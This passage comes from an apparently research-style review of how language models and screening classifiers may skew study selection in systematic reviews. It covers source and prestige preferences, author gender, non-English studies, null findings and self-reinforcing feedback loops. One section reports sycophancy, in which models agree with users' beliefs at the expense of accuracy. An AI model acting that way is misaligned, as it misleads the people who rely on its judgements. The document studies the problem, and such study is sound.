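### Source preferences when several papers can be chosen

An experiment on search agents comes closer to screening because it let models select more than one item. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 2,536 requests for scholarly works, along with requests for products and hotels. Each model searched the web, received up to ten results, and could select from them or search again.

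The researchers compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. A separate model judged whether each result met the requirements from its title and a short extract, with the website's name and address removed. To rule out effects of position, they also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every place.

All 12 models favoured some scholarly websites and avoided others. The website that appeared most often in scholarly results had an advantage of 16 to 34 percentage points over an average source, depending on the model. Another of the four most common websites had a disadvantage of 5 to 26 points.

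These gaps could partly reflect differences in content that the requirements did not capture. Song and colleagues therefore kept each title and extract the same and changed only the source label. Every model selected results more often in all three domains when the label named a preferred website. Hiding the source weakened the preferences.

Models sometimes chose a result from a preferred source over one that better matched the request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of the two. Models chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website. They chose it about 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and all three domains, so they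 don't describe scholarly search alone.

Academic prestige may not explain these preferences, because the sources were websites, not journals. But the experiment shows that a source can influence a model even when the model has explicit requirements to check and doesn't have to name a single winner. It also suggests that this influence is most likely when information is missing. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the preferences, which fits the idea that models use the source to fill gaps. An abstract that leaves out the number of falls creates a similar gap for a screening model.

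### Would the same preferences affect screening?

Screening prompts often contain no information about a paper's prestige or citations. The prompts in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), for example, include the review's criteria and the record's title and abstract, but no authors, journal or citation count. Preferences that depend on those details can't affect the decision unless the model infers the details from the text or recalls them from its training data.

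Some reviews do need to give the model metadata. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* points out that some eligibility criteria concern a study's language, date or publisher, and that a model may be unable to judge these criteria without metadata. A team that accepts only studies from peer-reviewed journals might therefore include the journal's name, and the model could then use it when judging the other criteria too.

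The task also matters. When a model must recommend only one paper, even a slight preference can decide between two equally relevant ones, whereas a model screening studies can keep both.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that ten papers are equally relevant, that each paper's chance of being picked is proportional to e^score, and that prestige adds 0.5 to one paper's score. Its chance of being picked rises from 10% to 15.5%, an increase of more than half. Now add the same 0.5 to the log-odds of inclusion in the previous section's screening example:

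| Decision | Without the prestige bonus | With the prestige bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of ten equal papers | 10% | 15.5% |
| Include a clearly eligible record | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Include a borderline record | 62% | 73% |

The difference is greater if the model always gives its most probable answer. It then picks the prestigious paper whenever two papers are otherwise equal, but in screening the bonus changes only the decisions on records that would otherwise fall just short of inclusion. The 39.2% from the recommendation audit therefore can't be used to estimate how many screening decisions prestige would change. A smaller effect, concentrated among borderline records, seems more likely.

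No published audit appears to have measured this effect directly, by changing the journal, authors or citation count on real screening records and counting how many inclusion decisions changed. The closest experiment, *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), had models make real include-or-exclude decisions for five reviews, but it tested a different kind of metadata by telling them what proportion of the records were eligible.

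When the models judged records one at a time, information about the proportion of eligible records changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of a Llama model's decisions, depending on the review, and between 0.5% and 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. When the Llama model judged records in batches, none of its 6,642 decisions changed. These low rates suggest that screening decisions can be fairly stable when the surrounding information changes. They provide little evidence about prestige bias, though, because this proportion gives a model no reason to favour one study over another.

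Prestige is more likely to affect a review through tools that rank records. If a team reads only the top 1,500 of 5,000 records, a small bonus for famous journals can push an eligible study from a lesser-known journal below the cut-off. The same applies to search tools that return a short list, especially those that rank by prestige on purpose, as RefAI does.

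## Are some authors, languages, findings or viewpoints less likely to be selected?

Researchers have directly tested how well models screen studies in languages other than English, but only in small experiments. Evidence on whether a study's findings affect its selection is mostly indirect. Evidence about authors and viewpoints comes entirely from other tasks, such as choosing references or answering questions.

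### Authors' gender, race and country

Models sometimes favour papers with male authors when only the names differ. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) selected 660 articles from 22 fields and gave four models each article's title and abstract, along with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works it had cited. In most tests, the models had to pick the ten most relevant works. The study replaced the real authors' names with invented English ones, all male or all female, and rotated them so that each paper appeared under both genders.

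The table shows roughly how much male names changed a paper's chance of selection, calculated from He's averages across all fields. A minus sign means papers with female names were more likely to be selected. The last column compares men's papers in mostly female lists with women's papers in mostly male lists.

| Model | Mostly male list | Mostly female list | Each gender when in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
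| GPT-4o | +6% | +4% | +9% |
| GPT-4o mini | +2% | +2% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet | +4% | −4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | +3% | −6% | −2% |

GPT-4o favoured male names whether a list had more male or more female names, while the Claude models tended to favour the majority gender. No model showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for male names.

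These effects are small. Choosing ten papers from 48 gives each one a 21% chance on average, so a 6% relative difference between the genders is little more than one percentage point. The bias grew with the length of the list and shrank somewhat, though not significantly, when models could choose more papers. GPT-4o's bias varied by field, and in the minority comparison it was about 11% in medicine and 5% in the social sciences. Telling models not to favour either gender made little difference.

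The models were choosing among papers that the article had cited, so all the candidates were probably relevant. Screening doesn't require models to choose among relevant papers, and its prompts usually omit authors' names.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no significant gender bias when they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 to name scholars from memory. They asked for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI research and repeated each request three times. They compared the answers with lists of 50 leading scholars per area that they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement.

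The gender balance of the scholars the models named was almost identical to the benchmark's. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer white scholars, and all three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries. None of these differences was statistically significant. Tian and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to reduce bias.

However, the benchmark was mostly male, so a model that matches it reproduces the existing imbalance. Fifty names per area are also too few to reveal an effect as small as the one He found. If 80% of a field's leading scholars were men, a 9% preference for men would raise their share only to about 81%. The results on race are even less certain, because the researchers inferred race from names, and different programs for doing so sometimes gave different results.

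### Studies in other languages

In the most direct test of language, GPT-4 found about the same share of eligible studies in English and in other languages when it screened titles and abstracts. Khraisha, Put and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?*, used it to screen records for a review of parenting among long-term refugees. It found 50% of the eligible studies in Arabic, French, Italian and Urdu, compared with 42% of the eligible English journal articles and 48% of the eligible English grey literature (documents published outside journals). At the full-text stage, it found all the eligible non-English studies but only 38% of the English journal articles.

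The 50% recall is based on only a handful of studies, since about one non-English record was eligible for every 20 that were ineligible. True recall could be much higher or lower. A 2023 model that missed more than half of the English studies is also a poor guide to current models.

GPT-4 did worse with non-English studies when extracting data, finding 36% of the available information in them compared with 75% in English journal articles. A non-English study could therefore pass screening and still contribute less than it should to the review.

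*Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis* (Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2025) tested a different approach on conservation research. The researchers used a multilingual language model to convert each title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a simple classifier on records that people had labelled. The best of 38 versions found all nine relevant studies in the test set and rejected over 70% of the irrelevant ones. With only nine relevant studies, the true recall could still be as low as about 66%.

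The test also left out records that may be the hardest to screen. An earlier review had found 111 relevant studies in Spanish, but Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues excluded the 42 that had no abstract. If abstracts are missing this often in other non-English literature, a review may lose more studies to missing abstracts than to a model's weaker performance in the language.

Neither experiment compared the same study in two languages. Some Spanish-language journals publish abstracts in both Spanish and English, so researchers could have a model screen both versions and count how often its decision changed.

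A model may wrongly reject a study even when it is perfectly translated, because researchers in different languages can use different concepts. Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *AI literature review systems*, give an example from research on electronic reading. English-language researchers use the word "remediation" for the way a new medium reshapes an older one. Spanish-language researchers study the same process in digital books, but they don't use the word *remediación* or cite the English works that introduced the term. If a review's criteria mention only "remediation", a model could reject an eligible Spanish study.

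Moulaison-Sandy and colleagues asked four AI tools to write a short review of e-reading research in both languages. Scite performed best overall and could write in Spanish, but only OpenRead let users specify the language of the sources. The test covered what review-writing tools can do and had no set of eligible studies for measuring recall.

Models often favour some languages when choosing among several documents. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models documents that were all relevant to a question and found that the models cited the English ones more accurately. The gap was larger for languages with fewer digital resources. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), models that rank search results favoured English and the language of the query. Documents in those two languages made up about 60% of one model's selection.

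Models don't always favor English. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models given contradictory information in several languages were less likely to use the Russian text than any other, and tended to prefer Chinese when the inputs were longest. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had models judge answers to non-English questions. Some almost always chose the English answer, while others almost always chose the one in the question's language. Like prestige, these preferences probably matter more for ranking tools than for screening.

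A flawed model could still improve on how many reviews handle non-English studies. The 11% rate of human false exclusions that Affengruber and colleagues reported in 2022 comes from a review of fibromyalgia trials. In that review, English-speaking reviewers used a ten-question guide to judge articles in 11 other languages. Native speakers' decisions showed that they had wrongly excluded two articles in German and one each in French, Turkish, Chinese and Korean. These errors probably happened because the reviewers couldn't read the papers properly, which should be less of a problem for a multilingual model.

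Many review teams don't try to include and translate non-English studies. Scotti and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the 2,271 reviews they examined had done so, and about 64% did not make clear how they had handled other languages.

### When missing non-English studies change the result

Reviewers who include only English studies often argue that this doesn't bias their results. For example, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between neglected tropical diseases and malnutrition* removed all non-English articles because its team had no translator, and cited earlier research showing that such a restriction does not cause systematic bias.

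If a review weights its studies equally and loses every non-English one, its average effect shifts by the non-English share of the eligible studies multiplied by the difference in average effect between English and non-English studies. With a share of 5% and a difference of 0.1, the shift is only 0.005.

Non-English studies can make up a much larger share. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (2021) screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages and found 1,234 relevant non-English studies, compared with 4,412 in English. The non-English studies were about 22% of the total, so the same difference in effect would shift the average by 0.022.

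Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues cite research showing that positive and statistically significant results are more likely to appear in English, so an English-only review may exaggerate effects. It may also miss local evidence that matters to policymakers. Non-English works make up an average of 65% of the references in national biodiversity assessments.

A model that is somewhat worse at screening non-English studies would cause less bias than an English-only rule. If it found 90% of the English conservation studies and 80% of the others, the shift in the example would be about 0.002 instead of 0.022.

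### Null and unexpected findings

Language models tend to predict that studies will find effects. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) had GPT-6 Sol predict the main results of 2,131 biomedical papers that first appeared after its knowledge cutoff, given only the research questions. The researchers did this to remove easily guessed questions from a test of AI research agents, not to study screening.

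GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 80% of the papers, including 63 of the 104 with null findings (61%). Memory of the papers is unlikely to explain this, since the proportion was similar (57%) for null findings that the model reported not knowing. Its predictions matched the direction and significance of 83% of the non-null findings but only 16% of the null ones. The 16% probably understates the model's accuracy, because it predicted no significant effect for about 39% of the null papers but seems to have often named a direction anyway, which didn't count as a match.

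Li and colleagues conclude that the guesses reproduce publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. But predicting an effect was also reasonable, because only about 5% of the papers had null findings. The model was less likely to predict an effect when the study had found none, so it had some ability to distinguish those questions from the rest.

This experiment shows that GPT-6 Sol has a prior expectation, but not that its screening is biased, because it was given no abstracts and made no inclusion decisions. A screening model can usually read a study's result in the abstract, and that result should not affect its decision because eligibility criteria normally concern participants, methods and measured outcomes rather than findings. The expectation is more likely to matter when an abstract omits an outcome, as in the tai chi trial whose abstract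 reported only balance.

To connect the two, researchers could take abstracts from eligible studies and write two versions of each, one reporting a significant effect and the other no effect, with the same methods and about the same length. Some pairs should leave out a detail needed to judge eligibility. The model would screen each version several times and predict the result from the research question alone.

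If expectations bias screening, the model should reject the versions that report no effect more often, especially where it was most confident of an effect. A study would need about 340 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 85%, assuming the decisions differed in 11% of pairs.

The closest evidence from actual screening comes from Dai and colleagues' follow-up analysis of their thoracic surgery reviews, which found comparable pooled effects with model-assisted and conventional screening. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the models were equally good at finding positive and null studies, because missing more of one kind than the other can leave a pooled effect almost unchanged.

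### Dissenting viewpoints

No published experiment appears to have tested whether screening models favour studies that support a dominant theory or the review team's opinion. The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They estimated that an answer was about 6% more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs. A model trained on such choices may learn to agree with its users, but the analysis doesn't show whether it would also select studies that support their views.

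Tian and colleagues found that in machine learning and natural language processing, models tended to recommend papers that developed existing research over more disruptive ones, which later researchers tend to cite instead of earlier work. They found no clear difference in the other two areas they studied. These results are only a rough indication of how models treat dissent, because a disruptive paper doesn't necessarily contradict the dominant view.

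It can be hard to tell a viewpoint effect from a legitimate eligibility criterion. If most studies casting doubt on tai chi were observational and the review accepted only randomised trials, a model that rejected most of those studies would be doing what the team asked. A fair test would take only studies that meet every criterion and compare recall between those that support the dominant view and those that contradict it.

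The wording of a request can cause similar confusion. If a team asks for "studies showing that tai chi prevents falls", a model that excludes trials that found no effect may be following instructions. *BASIL* (2025) makes a related point about sycophancy tests, where a model may be rational to change its answer because the changed prompt may contain valid evidence.

Screening allows a cleaner test of viewpoint effects. The team could keep its criteria fixed and add a sentence saying that it believes tai chi works, or that it doubts tai chi works. Although an expert's opinion may be evidence about tai chi, it isn't evidence about whether a particular trial counted falls, so the added sentence shouldn't change the model's decisions. If it consistently shifted them in favour of studies that agreed with the stated opinion, that would be a viewpoint effect.

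Quality criteria need more care because they leave room for judgement. A model told to exclude poorly conducted trials might judge the same methods more harshly when the result is unexpected. Researchers could test for this with abstracts that differ only in their results, but they would have to avoid results that are a sign of poor quality, such as an implausibly large effect.

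## Can skewed selection reinforce itself?

A screening model that is slightly less likely to keep one kind of study will miss some of those studies in every review. The skew could also grow if the model's decisions influence the data used to train it or a later model. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this a feedback loop, in which a trained model's decisions produce outcomes that affect the data collected for later training.

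In the cycle their survey describes, an algorithm learns from data, its output influences what users see and do, and the users' behaviour becomes new data. For example, people can't click on a page that a search engine leaves out of its results, and the absence of clicks can then look like a lack of interest.

### When a system learns only from where it looked

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically how such a loop behaves. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers can only discover crimes in the places they visit, so the software's decisions affect which crimes enter the records it uses later.

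The simplest version of the model has one officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next.

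If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at 50%, as it should. That value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share has a 95% chance of falling between about 29% and 71%.

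If the crime rates differ even slightly, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets practically all of the visits. With rates of 10% and 11%, for example, it should get only 52.4% of them.

Information from outside the loop reduces this effect. Suppose residents report crimes in both neighbourhoods, wherever the officer goes. If their reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, the second neighbourhood's long-run share in the model is 53.6%, which is nearly right. If the reports have only a tenth of the total weight, its share is 62.4%.

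Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the records by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits each neighbourhood. If 90% of visits go to one neighbourhood, the system drops 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those found in the other. In their model, the remaining records reflect the true crime rates. The correction can't help if the officer never visits one of the neighbourhoods.

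### Why unseen exclusions prevent correction

In a review, the neighbourhoods correspond to kinds of study, the visits correspond to records that people read, and the crimes correspond to eligible studies. Residents' reports correspond to eligible studies that reviewers find without the tool, such as through an independent search of a trial register.

Reviewers rarely see the studies that a model wrongly rejects, so the team can't use most of them to correct the next round of training. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general form of this problem, in which people observe outcomes only for the cases that a model selects, so only those cases can become new training examples.

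Suppose a model tends to reject tai chi trials held in community centres. If the team trains the next model only on records that people have checked, the training data will contain few such trials. It is worse if the team also treats unchecked rejections as correct, because the training data will then contain eligible trials labelled as ineligible.

Past decisions can distort test data in the same way, and a model will then look accurate if it repeats its predecessor's mistakes. For instance, Zabaleta and Lin labelled most of the title-and-abstract records in SciLitBench by a vote among several models. A new model tested on those labels will lose points for keeping an eligible record that the vote wrongly rejected. The benchmark's 1,800 hand-labelled test records avoid this problem.

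Feedback can also reduce bias when it brings in accurate information. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) includes a simulated recommender system that starts with wrong information about one group's interests. Users' responses correct this information, and the error has almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. People's decisions can correct a screening model in the same way, but only on the records they read.

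### How a small tilt compounds

A simple calculation shows how quickly a skew could grow. Suppose that eligible studies belong to two equally common groups, A and B, and that a fresh batch of both arrives in each round. Let *m* be group A's share of the tool's training data and *s* its share of the studies that the tool selects. The tool reproduces the mix in its training data but tilts the odds towards A by a factor of 1.2:

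*s* / (1 − *s*) = 1.2 × *m* / (1 − *m*).

The first round starts with balanced training data, so A gets 54.5% of the selections. If the tool then learns only from its last selection, each round's *s* becomes the next round's *m*. Each round multiplies A's odds by 1.2, so after *t* rounds they are 1.2^*t*. After five rounds they are 2.49, which gives A a 71% share.

Now suppose that only a fraction *f* of the training data comes from the last selection, and the rest comes from a balanced source. The next round's training share is then

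*m* = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) / 2.

| Round | All data from the last selection | Half from the last selection | A fifth from the last selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 56.8% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 58.9% | 55.7% |

When a fifth of the data comes from past selections (*f* = 0.2), A's share settles near 56%, only slightly above its share after one round. As long as the skew stays small, the long-run log-odds are roughly ln(1.2) / (1 − *f*). Feedback therefore increases the original log-odds by about a quarter when *f* is 0.2 and doubles them when *f* is 0.5. When *f* is 1, the log-odds grow without limit.

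If groups A and B have the effects from the earlier 40-study example (0.40 and 0.10, with a true mean of 0.25), one round of selection raises the review's mean to 0.264, and five rounds without any balanced data raise it to 0.314. If past selections make up a fifth of the data, the mean levels off at 0.267.

Weighting can also stop the compounding. If the team knows that A's studies are 1.2 times as likely to be selected, it can weight each of them by 1/1.2 in training. This leaves the original tilt in place, so A's share stays at 54.5% in every round.

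The calculation assumes that the tool copies the mix in its training data. A good classifier might recognise eligible studies from both groups even if one is rare in training, and then the skew would grow more slowly or not at all.

Research on model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on other models' output, found a similar contrast between replacing data and adding to it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors stay bounded if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data. Neither paper examines how models select studies.

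### Four possible loops in evidence reviews

Skewed selection could feed back into later selection in at least four ways.

| Loop | What the selections change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active-learning queue | The labels that rank the unread records | Simulated on completed reviews |
| Classifier trained on past decisions | The next classifier's training data | Recall measured after one round of training |
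| Citations | How often future training text mentions a study | Models' citation choices measured, later steps not |
| AI-written text | The text that search tools rank and learn from | Search tools' preferences measured, later steps not |

In evidence synthesis, nobody appears to have observed a complete loop in which a tool's skewed selections enter its training data and make its next selections more skewed.

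A language model with fixed weights can't enter the first two loops by itself because its selections don't change it, though it may repeat the same mistake in every review. It can enter them if the team fine-tunes it on past decisions or puts examples of those decisions in its prompt.

### Early labels in an active-learning queue

If the first records that reviewers mark as relevant are all hospital trials, an active-learning tool will rank similar trials highly. The reviewers will label those next, and the new labels will reinforce the pattern. Trials from community centres may stay near the bottom of the queue.

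Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews*, argue that ordinary active learning has this bias, and designed an algorithm to counter it. It describes each record as a mix of 300 topics, then measures how much of that mix lies outside the main topics of the records labelled so far. It multiplies this novelty score by the record's predicted relevance. Reviewers label the 25 records with the highest combined scores, and the process repeats. Once the labelled records cover 150 topics, the algorithm ranks by predicted relevance alone.

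In simulations on 12 completed reviews, this method found relevant studies more slowly than ordinary active learning at first but overtook it later. That fits the idea that early labels narrow the search but doesn't prove it, because a more varied training set could help even if the first labels caused no lasting drift.

Tests that changed the starting records found little evidence of drift. Teijema, Hofstee and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning-based systematic reviewing using switching classification models*, explain that drift might happen if relevant studies form several clusters, because a tool can become so specialised in one that it finds others only after somebody labels a study from them. But when they ran the tool 63 times on 46,376 records about depression, with a different relevant study to start each run, the starting study made no difference to how quickly the tool found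 the rest. Every run found at least 95% of the relevant studies within the first 5% of records.

Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, focused on the studies that were hardest to find. They took 5,920 records from a software engineering review, 48 of them relevant, and used each relevant paper in turn as the starting example. The hardest paper to find appeared after about 1,318 records on average, with a standard deviation of only 20. When they varied the model instead, the average was 1,682 and the standard deviation was 1,076. How the program converted text into numbers mattered more than which algorithm classified it.

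*Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) also found that the same studies tend to be missed. In 30 runs of a tool called FASTREAD, over 90% of the missed studies came from the same tenth of the relevant papers. Together, these results suggest that such tools consistently miss certain studies, and that which ones they miss depends more on how the tools represent text than on where they start. This can still bias a review, but the bias doesn't grow.

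However, the tests of starting records varied only one relevant example at a time, in two reviews. A team might instead begin with 20 well-known papers from the same research group. The simulations also assumed that reviewers label every record correctly.

Two features of active learning limit any drift. The first is that reviewers read each record only once, whereas a police officer can keep returning to the same neighbourhood. If reviewers keep reading, they eventually finish the hospital trials and reach the others, so the drift causes false exclusions only if they stop early. The second is that a team can change the model partway through. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), the first model had failed to bring up a key paper that the researchers already knew of. After they switched models, both screeners found it within two records.

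Starting with a random sample also keeps a team's favourite papers from influencing the order in which records are screened. For *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), two researchers labelled a random, stratified 1% of 15,808 records before the active learning began. Eight of the 158 were relevant, which implied about 800 in total. When their stopping rules ended the screening, they had read 1,693 records and marked 381 as relevant. They may have missed many, but an estimate based on eight relevant records is imprecise, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 1,500.

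Teijema and colleagues also repeated the depression meta-analysis without the 5% and then the 10% of studies that took longest to find. Its conclusions stayed the same, although the loss of a single study moved one subgroup result from just significant to just not significant.

### Classifiers trained on past decisions

When a team updates a review, it can train a classifier on the original decisions and apply it to the new search results. Any skew in the first review can then carry over into the update.

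Training on a single review's decisions may not work well. In *Can Machine Learning Support the Selection of Studies for Systematic Literature Review Updates?*, Costalonga, Felizardo and colleagues (2025) trained older types of classifier on 45 studies that a software engineering review had included and 83 negative examples. They no longer had the list of studies that the original team had rejected, so they took the negative examples from the original studies' references. The best classifier found only 63% of the 38 eligible studies in the update. The team could have discarded at most about a third of the records without losing any of the 38. The small training set may explain the low recall, so this isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

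A register of health promotion trials comes closer to a complete loop. Stansfield, Stokes and Thomas (2021), in *Applying machine classifiers to update searches*, trained classifiers on 19,759 records that people had screened for the register. The records included 892 randomised trials and 220 non-randomised ones. The team tested the classifiers on records from three other periods, then chose one for routine use. The table shows how that one performed:

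| Test set | Recall for randomised trials | Recall for non-randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 searches | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| 2010 searches | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| 2013–2015 searches | 98.8% | 98.6% |

Recall was lower for the less common design in all three sets, though the gap was very small in the last set. In the 2008 set, the classifier missed 7 of 365 randomised trials and 6 of 96 non-randomised ones. Stansfield and colleagues suggest that it missed a larger share of the non-randomised trials because it had too few examples of them and their wording varies more.

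They also suggest that training a new classifier on more recent screening decisions might improve performance. This could reinforce the skew in selection. The classifier removes records with low scores, so people no longer screen them. Eligible trials among those records would be missing from the new training data, and non-randomised trials would be over-represented among the missing trials.

The measured gap suggests the skew would grow slowly. In the 2008 set, where the gap was widest, recall was 1.05 times as high for randomised trials as for non-randomised ones. If the register retrained the classifier five times, each time using only the trials the classifier had last selected, and the ratio stayed the same, the share of non-randomised trials in the training data would fall from 20% to 16%. Keeping the original 19,759 human decisions in the training data would make the change smaller.

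In other systems, old decisions persist but do not necessarily compound. Cochrane's Screen4Me service compares a review's search results with records that its volunteers or its classifier have already assessed. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* describes an early version that could draw on more than 800,000 assessments and removed any record already judged not to describe a randomised trial. If one of those judgements is wrong, every later review that relies on it will lose the same trial.

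This reuse is already common in Cochrane's reviews. Scotti and colleagues found 65 reviews that reported using Screen4Me and another 14 that used only its classifier. For example, *Centre-based early education interventions for improving school readiness* used Screen4Me on searches from 2020 and 2021. Developers have also trained a newer model on the volunteers' labels. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* reports that this model has a recall of 99%. If that model learned from a wrong label, it might also reject similar trials that nobody has labelled yet.

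Continually updated reviews and registers have the most opportunities for feedback because they repeat the cycle often. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2022) describes training a classifier on the register's own inclusions and exclusions to help maintain the register.

Frequent retraining doesn't create a feedback loop if people label the training data. *A Systematic Online Living Evidence Summary of experimental Alzheimer's disease research* retrains its classifier whenever new publications arrive. The 4,182 training decisions come from four earlier projects, and at least two people agreed on each one. The classifier's rejections are not part of this training set, so they can't reinforce themselves through it. The team also logs the classifier's performance after every run.

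### Citations and future training data

Skewed selection could also reinforce itself more slowly, through the research literature. A model suggests a well-known study, authors cite it, later papers and web pages describe it more often, and the next model learns more about it. There is some evidence for the first and last steps. Models favour well-cited papers when they name references from memory, and GPT-4.1 reproduced references to well-cited papers more accurately.

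A simulation of recommender systems shows how the middle of the loop might work. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), simulated users accepted some recommendations, and the system added these to their histories before making new ones. This feedback can intensify a bias towards popular items, and it generally affected users in the minority group more strongly. Authors who ask a model for references may behave differently, since they can search elsewhere and already know part of the literature.

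Language models could also change why papers cite each other. When Liu and colleagues had six models replace citation sentences, a separate model judged whether each original and replacement supported the cited work, contrasted with it or just mentioned it. About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models'. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences with supportive ones. The opposite change was rarer, at 3.6% to 7.6%.

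The papers that models cited for contrast were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. The models' preference for highly cited papers was strongest in supporting citations. It was much weaker in contrasting citations, where two models chose papers with fewer citations than the ones people chose.

If authors adopted these suggestions, new studies that challenge earlier results might receive fewer citations. Review teams would then be less likely to find them through reference lists, and future models would be trained on fewer descriptions of them. GPT-5.1 cited critically about as rarely with live web search as without it, so better access to recent papers may not solve the problem.

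But the models could also broaden the literature in one respect. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases where the researchers could trace the connection, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. A model's suggestions might therefore help a study by an outsider, if the model's training data covered that study.

Liu and colleagues measured what models would cite, but not what authors published after using them. We also lack measurements of how much any change in what authors publish affects the next model's training data or its screening decisions. Even if every step happens, human choices and older text would dilute the effect, much as the balanced data does in the calculation above.

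### AI-written text in the literature

More abstracts now contain text that a language model wrote or polished, and some search tools, called neural retrievers, tend to rank such text above human-written text with the same meaning. This tendency is called source bias. Neural retrievers convert a query and each document into lists of numbers, then rank the documents by how closely their numbers match the query's.

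Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets of human passages and model-written versions of them. They scored each retriever by the share of the top five places that went to human passages minus the share that went to model-written ones, giving higher places more weight. A negative score means the retriever favours model-written text.

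The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured model-written text in every dataset. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, their scores ranged from −0.040 to −0.073. A score of −0.05 means that model-written text gets 52.5% of the weighted places. The preference was stronger on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, where the most negative score, −0.340, corresponds to 67%. Results for other types of retriever were mixed.

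To test whether relevance training caused the preference, the researchers took three retrievers without such training and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with labelled answers. On SciDocs, all three favoured human text before the training (scores of 0.028 to 0.268) and model-written text afterwards (−0.041 to −0.072).

The likely explanation is that relevant passages in the training data differ from the rest in style as well as content. Like model-written text, they tend to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words. A retriever that learns to score this style higher will also score model-written text higher. Predictability and word choice alone had only tiny correlations with the retrievers' scores, so other features must contribute.

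Changing the irrelevant examples used in training supported this explanation. When these were passages relevant to other queries, and so similar in style to the relevant examples, the average preference for model-written text was only −0.023. With the more usual difficult examples from the whole collection, it was −0.097 to −0.109. The more balanced training also made the retrievers worse at finding relevant passages.

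Older search methods that count matching words don't consistently favour either human-written or model-written papers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested four of these methods with queries written by people and with GPT-4's rephrasings of those queries. On SciDocs, all four slightly favoured human-written papers when people wrote the queries, though the difference was not significant for one method. All four favoured model-written papers when GPT-4 had rephrased the queries.

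These methods rank documents higher when they use words in similar proportions to the queries. Across the datasets, the difference in how closely the two kinds of text matched the queries correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with how strongly the methods favoured one kind over the other. A review team that uses a language model to write its queries could therefore favour model-written abstracts without intending to. This applies to ranked results. A conventional database search that returns every match does not favour documents in this way, although the choice of search words still determines which records match.

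Skewed selection would reinforce itself if people read and cited the higher-ranked papers more often, and developers then used those choices as new examples of relevance. The 2026 paper warns of such feedback loops, but its experiments measured only the ranking step.

Even a strong preference for model-written text would bias a review's result only if studies with such text found different effects from other studies. The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Researchers who write in a second language might use a model to polish their English, and a retriever's preference for fluent text could then make their studies easier to find. Older studies and those by researchers who avoid these tools could rank lower.

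## How can a review team detect skewed selection?
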